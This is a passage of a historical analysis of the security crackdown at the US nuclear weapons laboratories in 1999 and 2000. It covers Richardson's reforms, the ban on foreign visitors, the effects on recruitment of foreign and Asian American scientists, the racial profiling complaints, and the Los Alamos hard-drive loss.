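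Richardson agreed with much of Rudman's account of the problem but not with his solution. According to Government Executive's *The Science of Secrets* (1999), Rudman and Senator Jon Kyl wanted an agency largely free of DOE headquarters, while Richardson wanted headquarters to have tighter control over everything. Critics on the right thought Rudman's plan too lenient. The conservative Heritage Foundation's *Improving Security at DOE Weapons Labs* argued that the laboratories needed more oversight and asked Congress to reconsider a proposal to put the Defense Department in charge of it.

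### Richardson's measures

Richardson acted before either report appeared, announcing $8 million for computer security on March 17. On April 2, after learning that weapon codes at Los Alamos had been on the open network, he halted all classified computing at the three laboratories. According to *Statement by Secretary of Energy Bill Richardson* (Richardson, 1999), during the two-week shutdown staff blocked the transfer of files from classified to unclassified computers within a work area and put tamper-proof seals over hard drives. From then on, two people had to authorize the transfer of even an unclassified file from a classified machine. The laboratories also tightened the rules on who could see which classified files, and had to install software that searched outgoing e-mail for secrets.

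On May 11 Richardson announced a much larger package, which the Department of Energy's *Richardson Unveils Security Reform Package* (1999) describes. Until then each program office had paid for its own security and could spend less on it when research needed the money. Richardson moved these functions into one Office of Security and Emergency Operations with a separate budget, and created another office to inspect the results. He promised to ask Congress for $50 million over two years for computer security. The money would pay for random audits of individual users and for strict controls on removable drives, disks and anything else that could be used to remove files. Employees had to report contacts with foreign nationals from sensitive countries, and a banner on every computer warned users that the government could search it.

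The Department of Energy's *Richardson Selects Security 'Czar'* (1999) announced that the secretary had chosen Eugene Habiger, a retired Air Force general who had led the US Strategic Command, to head the new office. The holder of the post soon became known as the security "czar." The Rudman panel doubted that he could do much, because he needed the approval of a council of program managers before issuing any policy. He had no seat on the council, and its members were people he would be regulating. In August DOE's deputy secretary partly addressed this objection by ordering that all security money move to Habiger's office in the fiscal 2001 budget.

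The zero-tolerance policy was the best-known part of the package and the least clearly defined. The May 11 announcement declared every security infraction unacceptable, but reserved immediate suspension for verified breaches that risked a significant compromise or showed willful disregard of the rules. An attached fact sheet added that breaches of the first kind had to be intentional or reckless. Nine days later Richardson (1999), in *Prepared Statement of Secretary Bill Richardson*, told a House committee that verified breaches would bring automatic suspension, without mentioning these qualifications. A scientist who accidentally left a safe unlocked would not be automatically suspended under the fact sheet, but could easily conclude otherwise from the testimony. The policy's effects became apparent at Los Alamos the following year.

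Work also stopped at the three laboratories on June 21 and 22 for what DOE called a security immersion program, and on August 3 at every DOE site with a national security mission. The Department of Energy's *Security in DOE* (2000), written by Habiger's own office, states that the stoppages increased awareness and improved practice, but gives no measurements to support this.

Polygraph screening, meaning lie detector tests for employees in general, started more slowly. Richardson's plan of November 1998 already included testing scientists in sensitive programs, but DOE officials resisted until the national security adviser and the director of the CIA intervened. The department tested its own counterintelligence staff first. In August 1999 it proposed a rule for testing its own and its contractors' employees, which would have covered thousands of people at the weapons laboratories. Daukantas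 (2000), in *Energy labs tighten up*, reported that 466 of them signed a petition against it, organized by an employee group at Livermore. In December Richardson announced that fewer tests would be enough. Scientists disputed whether the tests worked at all, a question the National Academies later took up.

Counterintelligence grew faster than the other security measures. The Department of Energy's *Richardson Releases Reports on Security and Counterintelligence Accomplishments* (2000) lists a counterintelligence budget of $7.6 million in fiscal 1998 and $38.2 million in fiscal 2000. The headquarters counterintelligence staff grew from seven people, who had little relevant experience, to almost 40.

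The laboratories' past conduct gave defenders of these measures a strong argument. Edward McCallum, a DOE security official, testified in October 1999 that his office had been trying to improve computer security since 1995. In Nextgov's *Computer security at center of DOE problems, top officials say* (1999), he recalled that several laboratories had considered firewalls and passwords "unnecessarily expensive and a hindrance to science" and had often ignored policies requiring them. He was defending his own record, but the chairman of a House subcommittee similarly described how the laboratories had responded to inspectors' warnings five years earlier.

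### Congress closes the door to visitors

Richard Shelby, the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, introduced a bill on April 27 to keep citizens of sensitive countries out of the weapons laboratories. He conceded that people might think it draconian, but said his committee had been warning DOE for years and that Congress should "err on the side of caution" until the department had a working counterintelligence program. *Bill Introduced to Prohibit Visits by Some Scientists to Three DOE Labs* (1999), a bulletin of the American Institute of Physics, includes the text. Pete Domenici, a Republican senator from New Mexico, home to Los Alamos and Sandia, replied that scientific exchange was the "very lifeblood" of the laboratories.

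Richardson campaigned against the bill. In a May speech reported in AIP's *Energy Secretary Richardson on Securing the National Labs* (1999), he said that foreign university scientists wrote some of the best unclassified computer codes on atomic structure, and that American weapons scientists adapted those codes for classified work. He also told the House committee that the ban would hurt efforts to secure Russian nuclear material. American specialists could enter dozens of formerly closed Russian sites because Russians could visit unclassified parts of the American laboratories in return. After Russian Interior Ministry police toured DOE sites in July 1998, the ministry agreed to adopt American training for the guards at its nuclear sites. The laboratories had also trained international nuclear inspectors, including nationals of sensitive countries, for more than twenty years.

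Congress took some of this into account. It put a softer version into the defense act for fiscal 2000, which became law on October 5, 1999. The U.S. Code's *Restrictions on access to national laboratories by foreign visitors from sensitive countries* gives the result, which differs from Shelby's bill in several ways:

| | Shelby's bill, April 1999 | Defense act, October 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| Closed to citizens of sensitive countries | Every facility of the three laboratories | The same, except areas open to the public |
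| End of the ban | None stated | 45 days after officials certified new controls |
| Test for a waiver | "Necessary" for national security | "In the interest of" national security |
| Notice to Congress of a waiver | Ten days before it took effect | In the first week of the following month |
| Exemptions | None stated | Existing staff and assignees who had passed through a background review; programs to secure nuclear weapons and materials in the former Soviet Union |

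The act permanently required the energy secretary to complete a background review before admitting any citizen of a sensitive country to a non-public area. Congress asked DOE, the FBI and the CIA to finish each review within 15 days but did not require them to. The act also imposed the moratorium, which began on November 4, 1999. To end it, the directors of the FBI and the CIA and DOE's counterintelligence chief each had to certify that the visitor program at each laboratory followed DOE's orders and the president's directives, protected adequately against accidental disclosure and posed no undue risk.

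Richardson sent Congress the certifications on August 28, 2000, and the ban ended on October 12. The Arms Control Association's *Foreign Visits to U.S. Nuclear Labs to Resume* (2000) reported that he had approved only a limited number of waivers and that the ban had disrupted cooperation with foreign laboratories. The association wrote that the ban also forbade contact with laboratory scientists and use of the laboratories' computers, but the act mentions only admission to facilities.

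Los Alamos stopped hiring foreign nationals in the same month that the moratorium began. This freeze was apparently broader than the act, since Allen Hartford, who directed science and technology programs there, told Daukantas that it covered foreign nationals in general. Richardson was willing to consider exceptions. Hartford said the freeze had made little difference to that quarter's choice of postdoctoral fellows, because only three of the 56 applicants were foreign, but those figures don't show how it affected recruitment over the following year.

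Two other restrictions limited money for travel and research. Domenici (2000), in *Energy and Water Development Appropriations Act, 2001*, admitted to a parochial interest in the matter and told the Senate in September 2000 that scientists were working under "punitive restrictions on travel" and had lost research funds. Travel spending was capped at $150 million. The bill before the Senate would raise the cap to $200 million, although the House wanted a lower limit. The bill would also restore some of the money for Laboratory Directed Research and Development, which pays for research that the laboratories choose themselves. Neither restriction directly protected secrets, and both made the laboratories less attractive to the researchers they hoped to hire, who wanted to attend conferences and pursue their own ideas.

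The largest change was the creation of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) within DOE. Senators Murkowski, Kyl and Domenici had first planned to attach Rudman's proposal for the agency to an intelligence bill, but Congress settled on a compromise and put it in the defense act. According to Utt's Heritage Foundation paper, *Improving Security at the Department of Energy's Weapons Labs*, the administration considered vetoing the act on the ground that the compromise would do little for security. The NNSA began work in March 2000 and took over the weapons laboratories. Its first head was John Gordon, a four-star Air Force general who had worked at the CIA and Sandia. Domenici hoped that putting one person in charge of the weapons program would repair both security and morale.

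### Advice against the visitor rules

Richardson had asked the Secretary of Energy Advisory Board in March to examine foreign visits. Its working group concluded that foreign scientists could visit safely as long as the laboratories managed their access. The Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Advisory Board Releases Report on Energy Department's Foreign Visits* (1999) also reports the group's judgment that DOE "now has in place security reforms" that would protect national security. The group had ties to the laboratories, and one member was a retired executive of Lockheed Martin, which ran Sandia. It was too optimistic about the reforms. The board approved the findings on May 19, and less than four weeks later the Rudman panel wrote that an employee could still copy nuclear secrets onto a tape and walk out with it. That gap concerned cleared employees, so it does not refute the board's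 conclusion about visitors.

The National Academies' *Balancing Scientific Openness and National Security Controls at the Nuclear Weapons Laboratories* (1999) reported that no espionage study known to its committee had traced losses of classified information to foreign visitors or foreign employees. Klaus Fuchs was the only foreign national the committee could name who had worked at a weapons laboratory and spied. More recent spies such as Aldrich Ames of the CIA were native-born Americans. The committee warned that a response aimed at foreigners might waste effort and leave the real source of a leak in place.

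The committee also argued that the secrets DOE needed to protect hardly overlapped with the science it needed to share. Spies wanted detailed designs and the know-how to build weapons, while the laboratories needed outside work in the underlying sciences because they carried out only 1 to 2 percent of the world's research and development. Microelectronics companies already published research on materials while keeping the design and manufacture of their chips secret. The committee wanted DOE to build "high fences around narrow areas." It criticized the department's new guidance on sensitive unclassified information, which included rules on deemed exports. A deemed export is the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States, which the law treats as an export to that person's country. The committee feared that such vague rules would discourage conversations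 that had nothing to do with weapons.

The committee acknowledged that it had not seen the classified assessments. The absence of known losses is also weak evidence, because the laboratories had screened visitors poorly. But the Rudman panel did read classified files, and it found hard evidence of only sporadic penetration by foreign intelligence services. Like the committee, it wanted the visitor program to continue, with the burden of proof on the employee who proposed to host someone from a sensitive country. It advised the laboratories to treat visitors courteously but to assume that they might be collecting information for their governments.

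### How well the rules fitted the threat

Of the new measures, Richardson's computer rules most closely addressed what Lee had done, but they were poorly carried out. The Rudman panel learned that one laboratory monitored outgoing e-mail, as instructed, but not the attached files. At a hearing recorded in the House Committee on Commerce's *The State of Security at the Department of Energy's Nuclear Weapon Laboratories* (2000), the subcommittee chairman, Fred Upton, said that by October 1999 inspectors had found two laboratories where an outsider could break into the closed unclassified network from the Internet and some users had no password. These networks held export-controlled and other sensitive information, but not classified files.

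The permanent rule on background reviews also addressed a documented failure by the laboratories, which had admitted most visitors from sensitive countries without checks. Richardson had already restored the checks, but the act prevented later secretaries from dropping them.

The moratorium on visits is harder to justify as a security measure. It would not have affected Lee, who was a citizen, and the W88 data could have leaked from outside the laboratories. Chinese scientists had questioned Lee about warheads in China, and laboratory employees made 1,814 official trips to sensitive countries in 1998 alone. The duty to report foreign contacts covered meetings abroad, but the moratorium did not. Visits also led to contact, as Lee's 1994 encounter at Los Alamos showed, but few visitors ever entered a security area.

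DOE's visitor rules also had a gap in remote computer access, where the risk was arguably greater. Livermore had not applied the rules to foreign nationals who used its computers from elsewhere, because they were not on the site. Inspectors discovered and stopped this practice in 1999, but DOE still had no general policy on remote access by foreign nationals when Upton's subcommittee met in October. It issued one by the end of the year.

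The best argument for the moratorium was that it gave Congress leverage. DOE officials had outlasted one reform after another, but this ban would end only when the FBI and the CIA were satisfied, so the officials had a reason to finish the work. The certifications took almost ten months. Supporters could take the delay as proof that the visitor program had needed that much work, but scientists who had broken no rule lost contacts because of it. Congress could have attached a penalty to the laboratories' contracts instead.

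Upton thought the system lacked contract penalties. Inspectors had been reporting since the mid-1990s that Los Alamos did not properly protect classified weapon parts. The laboratory did little about it until 1999, yet DOE rated its security excellent or nearly so, which increased its senior managers' bonuses. Zero tolerance, by contrast, threatened individual scientists. In the defense act, Congress gave DOE new power to penalize the contractors, but the department could choose whether to use it.

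Progress on the older counterintelligence plan was also uneven. Cox told the October hearing that at least 10 of its 46 recommendations were still outstanding, and that the secretary could count some of the others as complete once Washington had issued an order, even if the laboratories had changed nothing. The House Intelligence Committee was disappointed with the first counterintelligence inspections of the major weapons laboratories, in which only Livermore did well. In January 2000, Habiger's office still listed a complete block on removing data from classified computers as unfinished.

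## Foreign scientists and recruitment, 1999 to 2000

The crackdown affected foreign scientists at Los Alamos months before Congress closed the laboratories to visitors from sensitive countries. In the spring of 1999, managers temporarily suspended foreign nationals from work, withheld smart-card access from foreign postdoctoral fellows and shut several people out of their offices. On June 4, while Congress was considering Shelby's bill, the Los Alamos Fellows described the damage in *Report on Foreign National Involvement at Los Alamos National Laboratory* (Wilhelmy 1999). The Fellows were 72 senior scientists and engineers whom the laboratory had honored for their technical work, and 14 of them were born abroad.

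### The Fellows' report

At that time 459 foreign nationals held technical positions at Los Alamos as permanent staff, limited-term staff, postdoctoral fellows or students, all doing unclassified work. Foreign nationals made up a much larger share of applicants than of the existing workforce. Between December 1997 and February 1999, 340 people applied for postdoctoral appointments, and 53 percent were foreign nationals. Of the foreign applicants, 41 percent came from sensitive countries, so a ban on citizens of those countries would have removed about one applicant in five. It would also have removed a fifth of the candidates selected for the most prestigious positions.

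In some fields the laboratory had hardly any Americans to choose from. It advertised a postdoctoral position in nuclear materials in *Physics Today* and on its website. None of the 24 applicants was a US citizen. The Fellows blamed the decline of the American nuclear power industry, which had left few American students interested in the subject. They also thought a citizens-only policy would drive away good American candidates, because professors would take it as a sign that Los Alamos no longer cared about scientific excellence and send their best students elsewhere.

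In February 1999 the selection committee's top five candidates for the Los Alamos Fellowships, which the director's office paid for, were all foreign nationals. Three of them, from Russia, China and India, turned down the offers. These three included the top two candidates, who told the scientists sponsoring them that conditions at the laboratory were the reason.

This is good evidence about only two people. The Fellows gave no reason for the third refusal and no refusal rate for ordinary years, and they acknowledged that universities and companies often hired the best candidates first. All five people chosen were foreign nationals, which was also unusual, since foreign nationals normally made up slightly more than half of those chosen for the top positions.

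The report is better evidence of what managers and staff were doing. Managers had declined to renew some postdoctoral fellows under newly applied criteria and had stopped some foreign nationals from applying for jobs they were qualified for. Some scientists who usually mentored postdoctoral fellows had decided not to recruit foreigners, whose future at the laboratory was too uncertain. Foreign scientists already there worried about straying into a "sensitive" subject, a category so vague that many thought it "better to do nothing than to get involved." Many were looking for other jobs, although the Fellows thought their positions were quite unlikely to be in danger.

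The Fellows wanted the laboratory to keep hiring foreign scientists and chose examples that supported their case. But they conceded that contact between foreign nationals and cleared staff created a risk of leaks, and that being on site gave foreigners a better chance of picking up sensitive unclassified information. They argued that such losses were small compared with what foreigners contributed. For example, a foreign national had helped invent the laboratory's method of processing superconducting wire, and without him there would probably have been nothing to leak. This argument holds for the wire, but not for sensitive information that came entirely from American colleagues.

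### Three foreign applicants out of 56

Allen Hartford, the Los Alamos manager, thought the hiring freeze had made little difference because only three of the 56 applicants in December 1999 were foreign nationals. But Daukantas also reported that some physical science departments drew half of their graduate students from abroad.

Hartford could be right about the hiring round while the laboratory was losing many foreign candidates, because a freeze can turn away only people who apply. If foreigners had made up 53 percent of the December applicants, as they had in the Fellows' count, there would have been about 30 of them. The missing 27 had no effect on the choice among the remaining 53, and Hartford was describing only that choice. Some had probably lost interest during the spring and summer, and others would have seen no point in applying to a laboratory that had stopped hiring foreigners.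 The freeze may therefore have reduced the number of foreign applicants, which made its effect on the hiring round look small.

The two counts are not a perfect match, as the quarterly averages show:

| Postdoctoral applicants | Average quarter, December 1997 to February 1999 | December 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign nationals | about 36 | 3 |
| US citizens | about 32 | 53 |
| Total | 68 | 56 |

The fall in foreign candidates from 36 to three is too large to be due to chance. But it is odd that the number of Americans rose by two-thirds during the scandal. December may have been a busy season, since students finishing their doctorates in the spring would apply then. The laboratory may also have counted only candidates it could hire or whom a staff member was still willing to sponsor. Either way, foreigners had largely disappeared from the pool, but the figures do not show how many chose not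 to apply.

A national shortage of foreign scientists does not explain the drop, because foreign graduates were staying in the country and other employers were hiring them. According to the Oak Ridge Institute for Science and Education's *U.S. Stay Rates of Foreign-Born Doctoral Students from Sensitive Countries* (2002), about nine in ten of the Chinese and Indian students who earned American doctorates on temporary visas in 1994 and 1995 were still in the United States in 1999. The institute did the study for DOE's security office, which wanted to know how many such graduates stayed and might end up at DOE laboratories.

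### Who left and who never came

In 1999, one of the foreign scientists working for Joe Thompson, a Los Alamos physicist whose research was unclassified, left because he no longer felt comfortable at the laboratory, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *After spy charges, foreigners feel unwelcome at labs*. Thompson also had to withdraw a job offer to a postdoctoral candidate he had been trying to recruit for almost a year, and a joint project with Russian scientists was on hold indefinitely. The new restrictions caused both the withdrawn offer and the stalled project.

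The best-documented departure is that of Feng Gai, a Chinese chemist who studied proteins that may be involved in Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease. According to a passage from a book by the historian Iris Chang, posted by Seton Hall University, DOE ordered him to stay home after Lee's dismissal while Los Alamos set up a new screening system for foreigners. The University of Pennsylvania then gave him a professorship and a new $400,000 laboratory. The Fellows listed an unnamed Chinese scientist, evidently Gai, who had turned down a permanent position at Los Alamos for Pennsylvania's chemistry department because of the uncertainty facing foreign nationals. Gai told the Monitor that he left partly because of the incident, though the professorship and laboratory might have tempted him anyway.

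The Fellows described two similar cases without naming the scientists. A Russian postdoctoral fellow had done prominent experiments on turbulence and had contributed to unclassified work on shock waves for the weapons computing program. He wanted to stay, but restrictions on using laboratory funds for foreign nationals prevented it, and he took a job at the University of New Mexico. The other, a Chinese-born scientist, had developed a sensor for biological toxins such as cholera. When the Fellows wrote, his group wanted to hire him but expected to lose him to industry.

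Scientists at Los Alamos warned off some candidates before they received an offer. David Pines, a senior scientist there, wrote in Newsweek that he had discouraged a brilliant young researcher from China from taking a postdoctoral position because he "felt his every move would be monitored." Personnel files don't show such losses or a slow decline in quality. Klaus Lackner, the acting associate laboratory director, worried about such a decline and told the Monitor that Los Alamos would fill its positions, but perhaps with less able people.

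Recruitment of US citizens for classified work also suffered, for a different reason. Douglass Post, who led about 100 weapons scientists at Livermore, told Daukantas that funding cuts for clearances kept recruits waiting months to start work. He had recently lost five people, one of whom waited 13 months for a clearance and then left for the software company Netscape. Post blamed low morale, the security stand-downs and competing offers from Silicon Valley. He added that high turnover sent people with classified knowledge into private companies, which did not improve security. David Cooper, who ran Livermore's computing directorate, disagreed in part. He said the complaints he heard were about a lack of trust, and that people who took jobs at Livermore understood the restrictions.

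The effects reached laboratories that did no weapons work. In June 1999, Irving Lerch, who directed international affairs at the American Physical Society, reported that a colleague at one such laboratory had complained of invited visitors being treated like "criminals." The complaint is secondhand, and Lerch was an advocate for open exchange. Some of the obstacles he described were unrelated to Los Alamos. Under a law meant to stop the spread of weapons technology, the government was reviewing visas for scientists from leading Indian and Pakistani institutions and denying some of them. Those reviews would have reduced foreign participation at American laboratories even without the Wen Ho Lee case.

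### The boycott

In March 2000 a California group called Asian Pacific Americans in Higher Education urged Asian Americans not to apply for jobs at the national laboratories. Ling-chi Wang, who taught ethnic studies at Berkeley, led the campaign. The Association for Asian American Studies made a similar call in late May, according to Democracy Now!'s *Downloading While Asian*. Both groups were protesting the treatment of Lee, who was then in solitary confinement awaiting trial. A web page supporting him included this warning to scientists: "You'll just be a high-tech coolie."

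The threat of a boycott was serious because people of Asian descent earned more than a quarter of American doctorates in science and technology. The evidence most often given that the boycott succeeded is Iris Chang's claim that in February 2000 no Chinese graduate students from China, Taiwan or the United States applied for the top postdoctoral fellowships at Los Alamos. Previously, she wrote, about half of the ten finalists would have been ethnic Chinese.

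The claim seems to have first appeared in her book, published a few years later, and her source for it is unclear. The nearest contemporary report is a New York Times article of July 16, 2000. Morgan (2000), in *Secret costs*, wrote that the newspaper documented a dwindling number of Asian and Asian American scientists applying for and accepting jobs at Los Alamos, which is a much weaker claim than that there were none.

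The absence of applicants from China and Taiwan in the February round is also weak evidence of a protest. The round came before either academic group had called for a boycott, and three months into the hiring freeze, when such candidates needed a waiver from Richardson to get the job. Chang's figure of half the finalists is hard to reconcile with the Fellows' report, which found that a fifth of those selected for the most prestigious positions came from all sensitive countries combined, including China and Taiwan. Both figures could be right if most of the ethnic Chinese finalists were American citizens, or if she was thinking of one exceptional round.

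Manuel García, a Livermore physicist, told Democracy Now! in June 2000 that Asians had stopped applying before the boycott, and that staff were leaving Livermore at twice the usual rate, partly for jobs in Silicon Valley. García gave no figures for applications, and he belonged to a group of employees campaigning for Lee's release.

The best testimony that the boycott itself mattered came from Richard Mah, the associate director for weapons engineering and manufacturing at Los Alamos. He said in 2002 that it had greatly affected the laboratory's ability to hire Asian Americans, according to CBS News' *Wen Ho Lee Backlash At Weapons Labs*. The freeze on foreign nationals cannot explain that effect, because Asian Americans are citizens. Mah had no obvious reason to exaggerate his own recruiting failure, although the laboratories were then negotiating with Wang and an official might have wanted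 to help reach a deal.

The deal would have ended the boycott in return for changes in hiring and promotion. Wang offered to help the laboratories recruit Asian American scientists once they signed. In June 2002 the NNSA was still reviewing the text, as Scharfenberg (2002) reported in *UC professor again urges Asian Americans to abstain from working at Lawrence*.

### The task force and the complaints

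Asian American employees had complained to Richardson well before the boycott. In spring 1999 Raymond Ng, an engineer at Sandia, and Joel Wong, an industrial hygienist at Livermore, gave him a short list of incidents that colleagues had reported to them. The Los Angeles Times' *Spy Scare Taints Labs’ Atmosphere, Asian Americans Say* described several. People snickered when someone with a Chinese surname stood up to lead a computer security session. A manager told an Asian American employee that "personal characteristics" would affect careers after the security breaches. Someone wondered aloud whether an Asian American colleague had got rich by selling secrets. Richardson considered the reports generally true, although nobody had verified every detail. According to the newspaper, it was hard to tell whether there was a significant backlash.

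Richardson set up the Task Force Against Racial Profiling in June. Its members were 18 senior employees of DOE and its contractors and a member of the US Commission on Civil Rights, and Asian American leaders joined some of its site visits. Its findings appear in the Department of Energy's *Richardson Releases Task Force Against Racial Profiling Report* (2000). Employees felt that others were questioning their loyalty because of their race, and some believed that counterintelligence staff were targeting people of Chinese ethnicity. Asian American employees suspected that they were losing promotions and good assignments. The new security rules had also left people unsure how to treat naturalized citizens as opposed to foreign nationals. Laboratory directors supported Richardson's policy against discrimination, but managers below them carried it out less consistently.

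The task force also noted a belief that the atmosphere was hurting recruitment and retention among all ethnic groups. Richardson, whose own measures had contributed to that atmosphere, said he feared a "brain drain" that would weaken research and eventually national security. He appointed Jeremy Wu, a civil rights official from the Agriculture Department, as ombudsman with direct access to him. In October 2000, the Department of Energy (2000) announced further steps, including more staff for Wu and an order for contractors to revise their diversity plans within 60 days. Richardson also wanted DOE to consider any failure to deal with profiling when it set a contractor's fees, according to CBS News.

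The same October announcement ordered DOE's inspector general to investigate whether profiling had occurred. Six months later, *Special Review of Profiling Concerns at the Department of Energy* (Friedman 2001) reported four cases of possible unfair treatment in the security process, none of which supported the concern about bias based on national origin. This was thin evidence for a general conclusion, as the inspector general partly acknowledged. Wu had declined to identify the employees who complained to him in confidence, and he kept few records, so the investigators never looked into those complaints. They also did not examine hiring, promotion, the general climate or the Lee case.

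Checking for a statistical pattern was difficult because the security program kept no central record of national origin. Security officials said that keeping one might look like profiling. GAO had run such a check in 1994 and found that three DOE offices suspended the clearances of some racial or ethnic groups more often than would be expected by chance. DOE disputed the method, and the inspector general could not confirm that DOE had followed up.

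Reactions to his review were divided. In *Investigation Finds No Bias Against Asians in U.S. Labs* (Glanz 2001), a Los Alamos spokesman called the conclusion encouraging and denied that the laboratory had ever profiled anyone. Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists said the review's narrow scope undercut the finding. Aaron Lai, a Taiwan-born climate researcher at Los Alamos, thought clearance procedures for Asian scientists had recently improved, but said Asian employees would agree there had been "very strong bias" in the period under review.

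By April 2001 Asian employees at Livermore had a complaint pending before California's fair employment agency, and in March 2002 lawyers filed a class action on behalf of hundreds of Asian American employees there. A month later GAO published *DOE Weapons Laboratories* (2002), which compared the pay and promotion of managers and professionals at all three laboratories in fiscal years 1998 to 2000. At Livermore, Asian men earned 5 percent less than comparable white men, and Asian women 8 percent less. At Los Alamos the gap was 3 percent for Asian women and not significant for Asian men. Over the three years Livermore promoted one Asian woman and no Asian men into management.

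Wang told Scharfenberg that GAO had confirmed everything he had been saying, but GAO had said that its analysis could neither prove nor disprove discrimination. A Los Alamos spokesman objected that the auditors had ignored education and years of service, but they had held both constant. He could more fairly have complained that they left out performance ratings. He also cited a study, commissioned by Los Alamos about eighteen months earlier, that had found no salary gap for Asian employees. Livermore said that GAO had defined the managerial category too narrowly and so had missed some promotions. Pay gaps take years to build up, and GAO's data began in October 1997, long before Lee's dismissal. The figures help explain why employees were angry, but they are weak evidence of the crackdown's effects.

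### How long the drop lasted

The laboratories do not seem to have published any later count of foreign postdoctoral applicants comparable to the Fellows' figures. GAO's study is the closest substitute, and it shows no collapse in Asian employment. Between 1995 and 2000 the Asian share of the staff rose from about 2 to 4 percent at Los Alamos, from 6 to 7 percent at Livermore, and very slightly at Sandia. But these are totals for 1995 and 2000 only, so growth before 1999 could easily hide a fall afterward.

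GAO also found that Asian managers and professionals were no more likely to leave than white men at any of the three laboratories. This is limited evidence about the scandal's effect, because the period studied included seventeen months before it. GAO also compared Asian with white employees while holding citizenship constant, so its result would not have shown whether foreign nationals of every background, or employees in general, had left in large numbers.

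The Fellows had predicted such an exodus in June 1999, writing that harsh restrictions on foreigners would almost certainly drive out many of the best American scientists as well. John Browne, the director of Los Alamos, said in late 2000 that overall attrition had not changed appreciably in the past five years. In Route Fifty's *Lab focuses on retaining staff*, he acknowledged losses in key fields such as computer science, but attributed them as much to private employers and cuts in travel and discretionary research money as to security. He was defending his laboratory, but he would also have had reason to report large losses if he wanted Congress to relax the rules. His statement doesn't address the strongest evidence of harm, which concerns people who did not come to the laboratories.

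It is probably impossible to determine how Asian American applicants fared. GAO tried to compare hiring rates but gave up because all three laboratories' records lacked much of the information on race, education and hiring decisions. The laboratories explained that applicants did not have to state their race and often did not. Livermore had agreed in 1989 to improve its tracking system so that the government could analyze its hiring, but it still reported gaps in 2001.

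## The missing hard drives and morale at Los Alamos in 2000

In the spring of 2000, with Wen Ho Lee still in jail, Los Alamos lost two computer hard drives that held secret details of nuclear weapons. Each was about the size of a deck of cards and fitted a laptop used by the Nuclear Emergency Search Team (NEST), whose scientists and engineers stand ready to find and disable a terrorist's nuclear bomb. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Lost Los Alamos Hard Drives Found Behind Lab Copier*, the drives contained diagrams and other details of American, French, Russian and Chinese weapons. At a joint hearing recorded in the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Loss of National Security Information at the Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2001), Senator Jon Kyl pointed out that terrorists could use the drives to learn how the team would disarm a bomb, and then booby-trap it.

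### From the wildfire to the photocopier

On the evening of May 7, as a wildfire closed in on Los Alamos, two NEST members got permission to enter the team's vault in X Division, the weapon design group, to move their equipment to safety. The locked bag that should have held the drives was empty, according to DOE security chief Eugene Habiger in Route Fifty's *Disk drives found, but Los Alamos questions linger* (2000). The two members took replacements from another kit, put the completed kit in a fireproof vault and did not tell the laboratory's senior managers. John Browne, the director, later told senators that he had been in the emergency operations center all night and that the team could have reached him.

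The laboratory closed the next day and began to reopen on May 22, when at least one team member went back into the vault but still told no senior manager. X Division's managers learned of the loss on May 31 and Browne on June 1, and DOE received his fax that afternoon. Browne (2000) gives this chronology in *Security Issues at Los Alamos National Laboratory*, his testimony to another Senate committee. Security staff interviewed 85 people about 200 times and searched safes, vaults and offices before the FBI took part. On June 16 an employee found both drives behind a photocopier in X Division, in an area that searchers had already checked more than once.

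Nobody established when the drives had left the vault. The last formal audit was in early January. Browne knew of an undocumented sighting on April 7 and a possible one on April 27, but had little confidence in either. The FBI settled on March 28 as the likely date (Orr, *Hard drives probably disappeared in March, FBI says*, 2000). Habiger concluded that the cause was human error, not espionage. The FBI closed its investigation in January 2001 without finding out who had moved the drives (Nextgov, *FBI ends Los Alamos investigation*, 2001). It found no evidence that outsiders were involved.

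### The Baker-Hamilton review

Three days before the drives turned up, Bill Richardson asked Howard Baker, a former Republican senator, and Lee Hamilton, a former Democratic congressman, to review the incident. They published their findings in *Science and Security in the Service of the Nation* (Baker and Hamilton 2000) on September 25, twelve days after Wen Ho Lee's plea. They had interviewed dozens of people inside and outside DOE, sent out a questionnaire, read the earlier reports on laboratory security, and visited Los Alamos and Sandia. On August 8 they held two closed sessions at Los Alamos with members of X Division and NEST, and promised not to name anyone who spoke.

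They did not interview the people whom investigators had already identified as possibly involved, to avoid interfering with the FBI. As a result, they could not explain how the drives had disappeared, and wrote instead about conditions at the laboratory that made such a loss unsurprising.

The first was confusion over who was in charge. Some DOE officials who oversaw NEST thought the laboratory was responsible for NEST's security, while an acting deputy administrator at the NNSA said his own office was. Laboratory managers thought the job belonged largely to DOE, particularly since the appointment of a security "czar." The laboratory's security staff believed NEST was special and exempt from their normal oversight. The contract clearly gave the responsibility to the University of California, but a former chairman of the university's advisory committee on the laboratories told the reviewers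 he had not known this. Baker and Hamilton concluded that security had come to seem like somebody else's problem. They thought the czar's office could not succeed because it was outside the chain of command, and wanted the head of the NNSA to have the responsibility and the authority.

They considered DOE's rules rigorous on paper, but so numerous that they might confuse people. Officials changed the rules often, sometimes in response to the press or Congress and without consulting the staff. Hugh Gusterson, an anthropologist at MIT, told Morgan that staff had to shut down their computers and lock their safes every time they left the room. As a result, some employees could not run programs they needed that took longer than the time between bathroom breaks.

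Baker and Hamilton concluded that the Lee affair, the fire and the hard-drive inquiry had together "devastated morale and productivity" at Los Alamos. They found employees anxious about the FBI agents and crime-scene tape in their offices, and about colleagues facing a grand jury. Some had taken out second mortgages to pay lawyers. According to Domenici, by early September about 40 veteran scientists in X Division had been under investigation for 14 weeks.

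The evidence for low morale is strong, since laboratory directors, employees and a senator all described it. The claim about productivity rests on what people told the reviewers, and the laboratory's output that year suggests otherwise. Browne (2001) reported in *Laboratory Report*, a statement to Congress, that the laboratory finished the first three-dimensional simulation of the explosion of a weapon's second stage eight months early and delivered detonators on time despite the fire. Browne was asking for money and wanted to show that the laboratory could deliver, but the NNSA could check these deadlines. A few months of fear might also do little damage to projects that were already well advanced.

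### How punishment can hide mistakes

Baker and Hamilton's main argument was that the crackdown had made security worse. Their argument starts from the fact that managers learn about most errors from the people who make or notice them. Browne told a House subcommittee that July that there were about 40 security incidents a year (*Prepared Statement of Dr. John C. Browne*, 2000). Most were minor, and staff had reported most of them themselves. He said he would be suspicious if an organization of 8,000 people reported only a few.

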